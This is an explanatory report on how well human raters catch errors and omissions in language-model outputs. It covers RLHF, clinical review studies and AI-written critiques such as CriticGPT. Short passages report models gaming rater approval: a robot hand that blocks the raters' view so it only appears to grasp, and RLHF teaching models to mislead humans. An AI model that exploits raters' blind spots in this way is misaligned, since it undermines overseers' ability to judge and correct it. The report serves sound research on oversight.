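# Helping human raters detect omissions and errors in language-model outputs

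## What does a rater do, and how does an omission differ from an error?

In human evaluation of language models, a developer or research group pays or recruits people, called raters, to judge the quality or correctness of a model's output, such as an answer to a question, a summary, a piece of code or a reply in a conversation. Developers use the ratings to train models as well as to test them, so a flaw that raters overlook can affect training as well as test scores. Raters overlook both errors, which are false statements, and omissions, such as a missing caveat, a side effect or a study with contrary results. Researchers have tried to help raters by showing them comments from a second model, lists of expected facts and evidence, and by giving them more time and training. An aid that helps with one kind of flaw may not help with the other. For example, highlighting can draw attention to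 a wrong number but not to a missing fact, because there is no passage to highlight.

### From a rating to a training signal

The simplest task is to score a single output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a five-point scale on which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. More often, the rater compares two outputs for the same prompt and records which is better and by how much. Raters may also mark particular flaws by ticking boxes or writing a comment.

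OpenAI combined these tasks when it built InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank four to nine outputs for each prompt. For testing, the contractors also scored each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it. One question was about hallucination (made-up content), and others were about violent content or harmful advice. None was about omissions, although a contractor could have recorded some omissions as a failure to follow the instruction or as lower quality.

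Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model towards outputs that raters prefer. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Raters compare its outputs, and developers use the comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. They then adjust the original model so that its outputs earn higher numbers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average, over all comparisons, of

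loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where r is the reward model's number for an output and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) turns a difference d into the probability that a rater prefers the first output to the second.

That formula does not include truth or completeness. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model learns human approval, and a model in training can exploit any gap between what is good and what raters approve of. Lambert adds that the preferred output is only better than the alternatives shown, so every output in a comparison may be wrong.

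Raters who overlook an omission can end up rewarding it. Suppose that raters compare a complete summary of a drug trial with a shorter one that leaves out a serious side effect. They like brevity and do not check for side effects, and they choose the shorter summary in 60 of 100 comparisons. The reward model's loss over those comparisons is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, where d is the shorter summary's reward minus the complete one's. This gives d = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A real reward model has to fit thousands of prompts at once, so no single pair determines its scores exactly, but if the same preference recurs across many prompts, training will favour summaries that omit side effects.

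Casper and colleagues describe a physical example of this. Raters watched two-dimensional images of a robotic hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object, because on screen that looked the same as reaching for it. They call the raters' position partial observability, meaning that the rater does not see everything the right verdict depends on. They add that limits on time, attention or care can have the same effect even when all the information is available. A rater with a forty-page source and five minutes is in much the same position, and the common practice of paying per item gives raters a reason to hurry.

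A persuasive output is one that somebody has written, or has trained or instructed a model to write, to win a rater's approval whether or not it is right. RLHF may produce such outputs even if nobody intends it to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives evidence that training a model for human approval can make its outputs harder to judge.

Developers also use an LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a human, for much of the rating. People are still needed, however. Lambert writes that cheap automatic scoring still depends on benchmarks and correct answers that people have to create, and that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

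### One trial, three flawed summaries

Take an invented report of a drug trial:

> Four hundred adults under 65 with frequent migraine took a new drug or a placebo for twelve weeks, 200 in each group. Migraine days fell from 10 to 6 a month on the drug and from 10 to 8 on the placebo. Days off work fell equally in both groups. Twenty-four people on the drug fainted at least once, against three on the placebo.

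A model writes three summaries of it, each with one flaw.

| Summary | Text | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A | In a twelve-week trial in adults under 65, migraine days fell from 10 to 4 a month on the drug and from 10 to 8 on the placebo. Days off work fell equally in both groups. Fainting was commoner on the drug (24 people against 3). | The figure 4 should be 6 |
| B | In a twelve-week trial in adults under 65, migraine days fell from 10 to 6 a month on the drug and from 10 to 8 on the placebo. Days off work fell equally in both groups. | No mention of fainting |
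| C | The drug eases the burden of migraine. In a twelve-week trial in adults under 65, migraine days fell from 10 to 6 a month on the drug and from 10 to 8 on the placebo. Fainting was commoner on the drug (24 people against 3). | No mention of the result for days off work |

Summary A contains an explicit error, meaning a false statement, wrong step or bug that a rater can point to in the output. To find it, the rater looks for the line in the report that matches each claim in the summary and compares the two. This may be tedious, but it ends once the rater has checked every claim.

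The same procedure finds nothing in Summary B, where every sentence is true. The flaw is an omission, which is information that the output should contain, by a stated standard, but does not. To find it, the rater has to work in the opposite direction, from the report to the summary, checking whether each fact in the report appears in the summary and, if not, whether it should. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine-written summaries of hospital records, similarly attributes the difficulty of detecting omissions to the lack of a fixed set of claims to verify.

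Two kinds of omission need their own names. The first is a missing caveat, where the text leaves out a condition, limit or uncertainty and a true statement misleads without it. If Summary B had also left out the words "under 65", it would still be true that migraine days fell in adults who took the drug, but a doctor with a patient of 70 could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The older term is half-truth, which *Beware of deception* (2023) defines as a partly true statement that intentionally leaves out details that would significantly change its meaning. A missing caveat need not be intentional, because the rater sees only the text and the doctor is misled either way.

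Not everyone draws the line between a missing caveat and an explicit error in the same place. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten kinds of hallucination in summaries of financial texts, including the "omission of qualifiers", in which the summary drops a hedge and makes a tentative claim definite. To tell the two apart, a rater can check the sentence that remains in the summary. If "may reduce" has become "reduces", the sentence claims more than the source supports, and the rater can mark it as an explicit error. If the sentence is still true and misleads only because a limit was left out, the flaw is a missing caveat.

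Summary C shows selective evidence, which means giving true evidence for a conclusion while leaving out known evidence against it. It opens with a conclusion about the burden of migraine, but it reports only the trial's favourable result on that burden and omits the unfavourable one. In journalism this is called cherry-picking. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a conservative German newspaper's report on a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper reported that half of those surveyed thought ARD's programmes politically balanced and 22 percent thought them left-leaning, but it left out the 19 percent who thought them conservative. An alert reader could have noticed that the published shares add up to well under 100 percent. Few omissions are this easy to detect from the text, and Summary C reads as a complete account.

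### What ought to be there

Calling something an omission means comparing the output with a standard, often another text. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) compares sets of names, dates, numbers and similar items. Hallucinated items are those in the model's summary that appear in neither the source nor a reference summary, which serves as an example of a good answer. Omitted items are those in the reference summary that are missing from the model's summary. If omissions were measured against the source instead, every detail that a summary rightly left out would count as omitted.

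Without a reference summary, somebody has to decide what matters, and that depends on the reader's purpose. Reiter, in *Dont ignore omissions!*, asks for the key content that a text needs to fulfil its communicative goal, and notes that unimportant material can make a text less useful. All three migraine summaries leave out the fact that each group had 200 members. A patient deciding whether to drive while taking the drug doesn't need that number, but a statistician weighing 24 cases of fainting against 3 does. For an employer interested in sick leave, Summary C is the worst of the three, while Summary B would be adequate.

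Lin and colleagues split the judgement into two parts. A sentence in the patient's record is salient if a clinician would include its content in the summary, and covered if the summary already contains that content. An omission is a sentence that is salient but not covered. They estimate salience from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past, so nobody has to write down a standard. But the detector will also rate content as unimportant if clinicians habitually left it out.

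For some outputs, the standard is the overall state of the evidence. Suppose that an earlier and larger trial of the migraine drug found no benefit. A summary of the new report need not mention that trial, but an answer to the question "Does this drug work?" should. A rater can't detect this omission by reading only the new report, however carefully. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) therefore compares several articles about the same event and looks for important statements that one of them lacks. Similarly, *RCMN* (2026) notes that judging whether and how a public message misleads often requires evidence about what it leaves out.

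A fact list is a written version of such a standard. It sets out what an output should contain and is drawn up before anyone checks the output against it. For the migraine report, with a patient as the reader, it might include the age limit, the change in migraine days, the result for days off work and the fainting.

A critique is a written comment about a flaw in an output, and a critic is a model that writes critiques. Critiques can cover omissions as well as errors. In an example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

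### Scoring the rater

Researchers score a rater's accuracy against a gold label, which is the verdict on an output that they treat as correct. The label may come from one expert, or from several experts and a procedure for settling disagreements. For omissions, the label can be no more reliable than the standard for what the output should include, and experts can disagree even on the narrower question of how well an output covers given content. In a study by Lin and colleagues, two clinicians independently judged how fully a summary reflected particular sentences of a record. Their agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

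Researchers can label an output more reliably if they plant a flaw in it, because they then know what the flaw is. Summaries A, B and C could be used this way. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, along with the "intended" critique that names it. They could then check whether another rater had found that flaw or had objected to something else. But an output with a planted flaw, or a supposedly sound one, may also contain natural flaws that nobody knows about, and a rater who spots one can look mistaken. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to notice than the flaws models produce on their own.

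Given the labels, two rates describe a rater's performance:

detection rate = flawed outputs that the rater flags ÷ all flawed outputs

false-alarm rate = sound outputs that the rater flags ÷ all sound outputs

Researchers also calculate detection rates per known flaw instead of per output. If a rater finds one of three flaws planted in a summary, the rate is 1 out of 1 per output but 1 out of 3 per flaw. A rater raises a false alarm about an omission by complaining that a sound summary lacks something it did not need, such as the group sizes in a leaflet for patients.

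A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate beside it. A rater who flags everything detects every flaw. In less extreme cases, imagine that each output arouses some degree of suspicion, that flawed outputs arouse more of it on average, and that the rater flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, though the rater has become no better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. A standard measure of that ability is

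d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.1 becomes −1.28). It assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve of equal width for flawed and sound outputs. With 100 flawed and 100 sound summaries, the figures might be:

| Condition | Flawed summaries flagged | Sound summaries flagged | d′ | Correct verdicts |
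|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 50 | 10 | 1.3 | 70% |
| Aid that lowers the threshold | 70 | 22 | 1.3 | 74% |
| Aid that improves discrimination | 70 | 10 | 1.8 | 80% |

Both aids raise the detection rate from 50 to 70 percent. Telling raters that most of the summaries contain a flaw might raise it as much as the threshold-lowering aid does. That aid also slightly raises the share of correct verdicts, because the unaided rater was too reluctant to flag summaries, given that half of them were flawed.

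Averages can also hide the harm done by an assistant that is sometimes wrong. Over-reliance means doing worse with an assistant than without it on the items it gets wrong. Suppose an assistant judges 80 of 100 summaries correctly. Alone, a rater judges 56 of those 80 correctly, and 14 of the other 20. With the assistant, the rater gets 72 of the 80 right but only 6 of the 20. The total rises from 70 to 78, but accuracy on the items the assistant got wrong falls from 70 percent to 30. Omissions can lead to this kind of over-reliance. An assistant that checked Summary B sentence by sentence would find each one accurate, and a rater who took that as a verdict on the whole summary might never open the report and learn about the fainting.

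## How often do unaided raters miss omissions and errors?

Most measurements of unaided reviewers come from medicine, where clinicians check text that a model has drafted from a consultation or a patient's record. On average, they miss between 40 and 75 percent of omissions, depending on the task. They also miss many explicit errors, and the evidence that omissions are harder to find is weaker than people often assume.

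### How common omissions are

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, give one of the most detailed counts. They had a language model write 450 clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations, and recruited 50 doctors to check the notes against the transcripts, with two doctors per note. The doctors marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant and the note left it out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

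The doctors marked 1,712 omitted sentences and 191 hallucinated ones, or nearly four omissions per note and one hallucination in every two or three notes. The published rates, 3.45 percent for omissions and 1.47 percent for hallucinations, make the gap look smaller. This is because Asgari and colleagues divided the omissions by the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts but the hallucinations by the 12,999 sentences in the notes. The doctors rated 44 percent of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17 percent of the omissions. There were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84), because omissions were so much more common.

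The rates also depended on the prompt. One set of 25 notes had 24 major omissions, while a set written with a different prompt had 10.

Other audits have looked at AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the record. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54 and 86.3 percent of all errors. Omissions were less dominant in their own census of 565 notes from three commercial scribes. A panel of language models confirmed at least one failure in 31.3 percent of the notes, and an omission in 87 notes, or 15 percent. However, the panel applied a strict standard, and when Fox and colleagues varied the review instructions, the share of notes with a reported problem ranged from 27.8 to 96.5 percent.

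Omissions are also more common in summaries of long documents. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had one language model summarise five kinds of text and a stronger one label the flaws. In the table below, "omitted" is the share of source sentences that the stronger model labelled as important but missing from the summary, and "unsupported" is the share of summary sentences without support in the source.

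| Source text | Average length in sentences | Source length ÷ summary length | Omitted | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 1.6 | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 1.8 | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Records of a hospital stay | 115 | 6.7 | 48.6% | 6.1% |
| Biomedical research articles | 169 | 12.9 | 43.5% | 4.4% |
| Sets of notes for a discharge summary | 359 | 10.0 | 61.0% | 8.5% |

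The highest omission rates partly reflect a broad standard for what counts as important. In the last row, the labelling model labelled about 219 sentences' worth of content as missing from a summary of about 36 sentences, which is more than a summary of that length could have held.

The research articles are the closest of these to an ordinary long document, but they are still biomedical. Reiter lists machine translation, weather forecasts and coding assistants among the fields where researchers have reported omissions as a serious problem, but medicine is the only field where he knows of papers that find them a bigger problem than hallucinations. This may be partly because few people have looked. In a quick search of papers from ACL 2025, a leading language technology conference, he found 96 that mentioned hallucination and none that mentioned omission.

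His main medical example is about advice, which is closer than a clinical note to the answers most raters judge. Wu and colleagues (2025) asked models for recommendations on 100 real cases. The models gave responses that could cause serious harm in 23 percent of the cases, and 76 percent of those responses were omissions.

Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians' own notes contain, on average, at least one error and four omissions. Fox and colleagues had language models audit 98 clinician-written notes that researchers use as reference answers, and the models found a material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. Missing facts made up 56 percent of the discrepancies in the 53 British notes, and gold labels based on such notes will omit the same facts.

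### What clinicians catch without help

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested reviewers with planted flaws. They asked 20 primary-care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area to deal with 18 simulated messages from patients. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending, and four of the drafts were flawed. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flaws:

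- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

The drug name and the vaccine advice are explicit errors. The other two flaws are mainly omissions, because the reply leaves out the warning that the patient's symptoms call for. Telling a parent that a child has a stomach bug is also false, however.

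Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with each flaw, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The missed ketoacidosis was among the flaws caught least often, with only five physicians flagging it.

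Seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 missed each flaw, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the flaw in. Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance, and 75 percent thought its drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

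These figures are detection rates only, with no false-alarm rate for the 14 sound drafts beside them.

Reviewers in Bedi and colleagues' study could compare the summary with its source document, which made their task easier in one respect. Three clinicians carried out 75 reviews, some with an aid and some without, and found 50.4 percent of the omissions when unaided. Fox and colleagues regard this as an optimistic upper bound, since reviewers in practice may not have the source.

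But the figure could also be too low. A language model decided what counted as an omission, and clinicians do not fully agree with it or with each other, so some of the omissions that reviewers "missed" may be content they noticed and considered unnecessary. In a separate check on 46 documents, Bedi and colleagues measured agreement on omissions with the F1 score, which is 1 when two raters mark exactly the same sentences and 0 when they mark none in common. Two clinicians scored 0.85 against each other on hospital records and 0.72 on doctor–patient conversations. The model scored slightly lower against clinicians, at 0.80 and 0.66.

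The highest detection rate for omissions comes from an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2026), cited by Fox and colleagues, in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports. They found 61.8 percent on average, with individual rates from 42 to 92 percent. A careful reader could notice these gaps from the report alone. The missing warning about a blood clot and the missing side effect in the migraine example leave no such gap in the text.

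Flaws of any kind may be easier to find when they disrupt the text. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A misheard word often produces a sentence that makes no sense. Language models seldom make such mistakes, and readers have less reason to stop at an error in fluent prose.

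### Are omissions harder to find than errors?

Many writers, including Reiter, say that omissions are harder to detect than errors. *For the record* suggests that omissions may be particularly difficult because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The migraine summaries showed that this is plausible, but it is an argument about how people search, and a reviewer who does not check the claims properly will miss errors too.

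To compare how often raters miss omissions and errors, researchers need detection rates for both from the same reviewers on the same task. Fox and colleagues collected every published human detection rate they could find, and only Biro's study allows that comparison.

| Study | Reviewers | Explicit errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians, patient's message at hand | About a quarter to a third found | About a quarter to a third found |
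| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians, source document at hand | – | 50.4% found |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists, missing words only | – | 61.8% found |
| Ben Abacha and colleagues | 2 physicians, clinical texts without a source | 81% and 69% of verdicts correct | – |

Fox and colleagues take Biro's result as a sign that people do not share the weakness of LLM judges, which do far worse on omissions than on errors. They call the comparison "indicative only", but even that may be too strong. If two of the four flaws were omissions, the physicians gave 40 verdicts on each kind. With about a third of each kind found, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 20 percentage points, even if one treats the verdicts as independent, which they were not because each physician contributed two of each kind. True detection rates of 40 percent for errors and 25 percent for omissions could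 easily have produced the same results.

Two examples are also too few to represent a kind of flaw. Physicians had to know the current guidance to catch the outdated vaccine advice, just as they had to rely on their own knowledge to notice the missing warnings. A study that planted wrong numbers, with the correct ones in a document on the same screen, might have found a large gap between the detection rates for errors and omissions.

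Comparing different rows of the table does not help much either, because the omission rates alone vary from about a quarter to 61.8 percent. The task therefore matters at least as much as any difference between omissions and errors. The figures from Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) measure overall accuracy, not detection rates. Each clinical text in their collection, MEDEC, is either correct or contains one wrong statement, and the two physicians scored a point for every correct verdict on either kind of text. If half the texts were flawed, 69 percent accuracy could mean that they detected 50 percent of the flawed texts and raised false alarms on 12 percent of the correct ones, or that they detected 70 percent and raised false alarms on 32 percent.

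Part of the difficulty with omissions may be agreeing on what counts as one, rather than noticing them. In Fox and colleagues' census, language models proposed possible failures and a panel of other models tried to verify them. The panel upheld 32.2 percent of the alleged wrong doses and 24.6 percent of the alleged fabrications, but only 6.1 percent of the alleged omissions. The panel may have missed some real omissions, but a physician on the research team who examined ten of the rejected ones agreed with eight of the rejections and abstained on the other two. Most of the rejected complaints seem to have concerned facts that the note did not need or that it gave elsewhere. A human rater who notices a missing fact has to make the same judgement, and may reasonably decide not to report it.

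Fox and colleagues built a public set of clinical notes that could be used for a better test. Each flawed note has one planted flaw and is paired with a correct version. In 293 notes a fact was removed, and in 202 a fact was added or altered. The consultation transcript is available for every note. Fox and colleagues tested language models on these notes but did not test people. Giving the same notes to clinicians would show whether they find omissions harder to detect than added or altered facts, and by how much. The correct versions would be used to measure their false-alarm rate.

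Such a test could also cover facts that are missing from one section of a clinical note but appear in another, a case for which Fox and colleagues found no human data. In the sound notes, 32 percent of the facts appeared in more than one place. A model might therefore leave an examination finding out of the examination section but still refer to it in the diagnosis. A reviewer who reads to the end may still learn the fact, but is less likely to notice that it is missing from the section where a colleague would look for it.

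It is a reasonable guess that people find omissions harder to detect than errors, but no good measurement supports it yet. The evidence that unaided reviewers miss a great many of both is much stronger, since it does not depend on comparing the two.

### Crowdworkers and rare bad answers

In Saunders and colleagues' experiment with summaries, unaided raters found 27 percent of the planted flaws. This is close to the result for Biro's physicians, though the tasks were very different. Many people who rate model outputs are contractors or crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the topic, so one might expect them to do worse than doctors reviewing clinical text, who know the subject and can often tell what a note should contain.

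Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, tested whether crowdworkers and panels of language models could identify the low-quality texts in a set of longer free-form ones. Both had difficulty, though the models did better overall. Because low quality is a broad category, the result does not show whether the crowdworkers had more trouble with omissions or with errors. But it suggests that the high miss rates are not limited to medicine or to busy doctors.

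Li and colleagues also note that poor outputs are becoming rarer, which makes the raters' job harder in a way that detection rates don't show. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are poor, and that a rater detects half of them but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the good answers. The rater flags 25 poor answers and 95 good ones, so only about one flag in five is right. If 500 of the answers were poor, five in six of the same rater's flags would be right.

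Raters may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. If Biro and colleagues are right about vigilance, physicians who see one flawed draft in a hundred messages will miss a larger share of flawed drafts than those who saw four in eighteen. Assertive wording could reduce detection further, but none of the experiments above was designed to test outputs written to persuade the reviewer.

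## Do AI-written critiques help raters find what is missing?

When raters see critiques written by a model, they report more flaws, and in summaries many of the additional flaws are omissions. The main evidence comes from two OpenAI experiments, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024. Neither gives a separate detection rate for omissions, and the models that write the critiques sometimes report flaws that do not exist.

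A critique could be especially useful for omissions because the rater doesn't have to search the whole source for them. If a critic comments that Summary B of the migraine trial should mention fainting, the rater only needs to confirm that the report mentions it and the summary does not, then decide whether it matters. But the critic has to find the omission first, and LLM judges are known to be weak at this.

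### An experiment with summaries

Saunders and colleagues ran the first test of this kind. They trained a language model to write short summaries and to imitate critiques that contractors had written. Each summary covered one topic in a passage, such as the setting of a story. The passages were roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long and came from short stories, Wikipedia and news sites.

Contractors then acted as raters and wrote as many different critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful the model estimated each one to be, and could adopt any of them with a click and edit the wording. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one that a contractor tried to write well, and one in which the same contractor deliberately hid a flaw. Two raters reviewed each summary, one with the model's critiques and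 one without.

The contractors who had hidden the flaws then checked whether raters had found them, and judged whether each critique was valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The margins are one standard error. The gain in planted flaws found is 18 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 32, assuming the two groups are independent. The gain is very likely real, but its size is uncertain.

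Haste does not easily explain the low rate among unaided raters. They had no time limit, OpenAI paid them by the hour, and their instructions were to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90 percent of the time. In an earlier version of the experiment, raters stopped after about six minutes on average, whether or not they had eight critiques to read, evidently thinking they had finished when they had not.

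The nearly constant share of valid critiques suggests that the raters did not simply accept whatever the model proposed. But they made more critiques in total, and the published figures imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, about the same proportional increase as for planted flaws found. Without a set of summaries known to be sound, we cannot tell how much of the gain in planted flaws found came from raters getting better at telling real flaws from false ones, and how much came from a greater readiness to criticize.

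Most of the aided raters' critiques came directly from the model, and the raters edited only 15.3 percent of those they adopted. They also made more critiques when the model offered more. In the earlier version, raters made 0.74 critiques per summary without help, 1.06 when they saw four model critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. Aided raters therefore mainly chose among the model's suggestions, and they still had to find any flaw it had not suggested themselves.

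### How many of the flaws were omissions?

Raters put each critique into one of four categories: coverage, accuracy, coherence or other. A coverage critique is a complaint that the summary omits relevant information from the passage. With help, raters made more critiques in every category. Coverage critiques increased the most, while accuracy critiques increased modestly. Most of the model's own critiques were also about coverage.

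Despite this result, models could still be bad at noticing important omissions, because it is easy to find something that a summary leaves out and much harder to find an omission that matters. One of the randomly chosen examples that Saunders and colleagues published asks what is strange about a story. The model's answer is that the story is about a world with an eighth day. Its critique is that the answer should mention that not everyone lives in all eight days. A rater marked this critique as helpful. It may be, but a critic could make a similar complaint about almost any one-sentence answer.

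Most of the additional critiques in the experiment were minor, although raters also found more flaws that they considered major or critical. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some critiques were nit-picking. When two raters compared the helpfulness of critiques, they agreed only about 75 percent of the time. The number of coverage critiques is therefore a poor measure of how many important omissions raters detected.

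The planted flaws are a better measure because the instructions called for severe ones. The instructions also called for variety, including accuracy flaws, which contradict the passage, and coverage flaws, which leave out important details that are easy to overlook. The planted flaws therefore included omissions, but the published detection rate combines both kinds. If half the planted flaws were omissions, detection of omissions might have risen from 27 to 60 percent while detection of errors rose only from 27 to 30 percent, or the other way round. OpenAI released the misleading summaries with the intended critiques, so somebody could sort the flaws by kind and calculate a detection rate for each.

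Even a large gain in finding omissions might not carry over to other tasks. Here, the critic and the rater could use the topic to judge what the summary should include, and anything it left out was in the passage. If an answer about whether a drug works omitted a trial with contrary results, the critic would need to know about the trial, and the rater would need a way to confirm that it exists.

The experiment gives some evidence about outputs written to mislead, since the contractors hid the flaws on purpose. But they wrote each summary once and did not see the model's critiques, so they could not revise the text to withstand them.

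It is also unclear whether the critiques would have improved the ratings that developers use for training. Saunders and colleagues first asked raters to compare two summaries, as in most RLHF, and treated the combined judgement of five unaided people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people improved a single rater's accuracy, but the model's critiques made only a small difference, within the margin of error. The researchers then switched to counting critiques, which made an effect easier to measure.

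When raters scored single summaries by the model, the critiques raised the share in which they found a flaw from 54 to 78 percent and lowered the average score from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower scores may have been more accurate, but these summaries had no gold labels to check them against.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to code written by ChatGPT. They trained their critic, a GPT-4-family model called CriticGPT, with RLHF, whereas Saunders's critic had learned by imitating human critiques. For this training, they used planted bugs to help contractors judge which critiques were good.

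Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They then ran an existing critic on the altered code to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though this requirement was not strictly enforced. Each contractor then compared four critiques of the code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor ranked the critiques overall and rated whether each one named the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem. The overall rankings were used as the preference data for the RLHF training.

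To measure unaided performance, McAleese and colleagues had contractors from the same pool review code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers think this is mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews. They also mention gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some of the bugs.

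Other contractors began with a critique from CriticGPT and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. On code with bugs that an earlier rater had caught, judges preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones in 60.4 percent of comparisons, and CriticGPT's unedited critiques to human ones in 62.8 percent, so editing produced no measurable gain in overall preference. Editing did reduce the number of invented bugs and nitpicks, though the joint critiques still contained more of them than critiques written by people alone.

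A critique counted as comprehensive if it missed no clear and severe problem in the code. For example, if a program's only problem was a wrong formula and no parts were missing, a critique that named the wrong formula would be comprehensive. The higher ratings for comprehensiveness are therefore not evidence that the contractors found more omissions.

Some of the planted bugs may have been omissions, such as a deleted safety check, but McAleese and colleagues do not report omissions separately. They found that CriticGPT had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. If contractors mostly plant errors by altering code rather than removing it, a critic trained on their work may learn to ignore omissions. Raters who rely on that critic would then miss omissions too, as would a reward model trained on their ratings.

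In a different experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem, without running the code. One solution had passed a set of automatic tests and the other had failed. Critiques from an early critic of GPT-4 size made no significant difference to the contractors' accuracy. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the task was unfairly hard for the critic, because they had to sample many solutions to find ones that could fool the contractors but sampled only one critique of each. Still, this experiment and Saunders's comparison task come closest to the choice that raters make in RLHF, and model-written critiques produced no clear gain in either.

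### Real and invented bugs

A longer critique is more likely to name a given bug, but it is also more likely to contain an invented one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that allowed them to adjust this balance without retraining CriticGPT. Each comment in a critique is attached to a quotation from the code, and the procedure repeatedly forces the critic to start a new quotation and comment on it. It generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

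reward-model score + λ × number of quotations

where λ sets how much an additional quotation is worth. Imagine a critique with two comments and a reward-model score of 1.0, and another with five comments and a score of 0.4. With λ at 0.1 the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique wins. With λ at 0.3 they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the longer one wins.

For a given level of comprehensiveness, the critiques that human reviewers and CriticGPT produced together contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own critiques at any setting of λ. But McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance between comprehensiveness and invented problems would produce the best training data, because finding out would mean collecting ratings and training a model separately at each setting.

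The answer probably differs between errors and omissions. A rater can often dismiss an invented bug by running the code. If a critic claims that a summary lacks a fact it contains, the rater can dismiss the claim by finding the fact. With omissions, the more common problem is probably comments that are accurate but unimportant, such as a complaint that the migraine summaries leave out group sizes. Raters can't tell whether a fact is important enough to include by searching the text, so a long list of such comments could take them a lot of time.

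### Answers that a rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, so they are closer to the answers in the rest of this report. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24 percent of cases, agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

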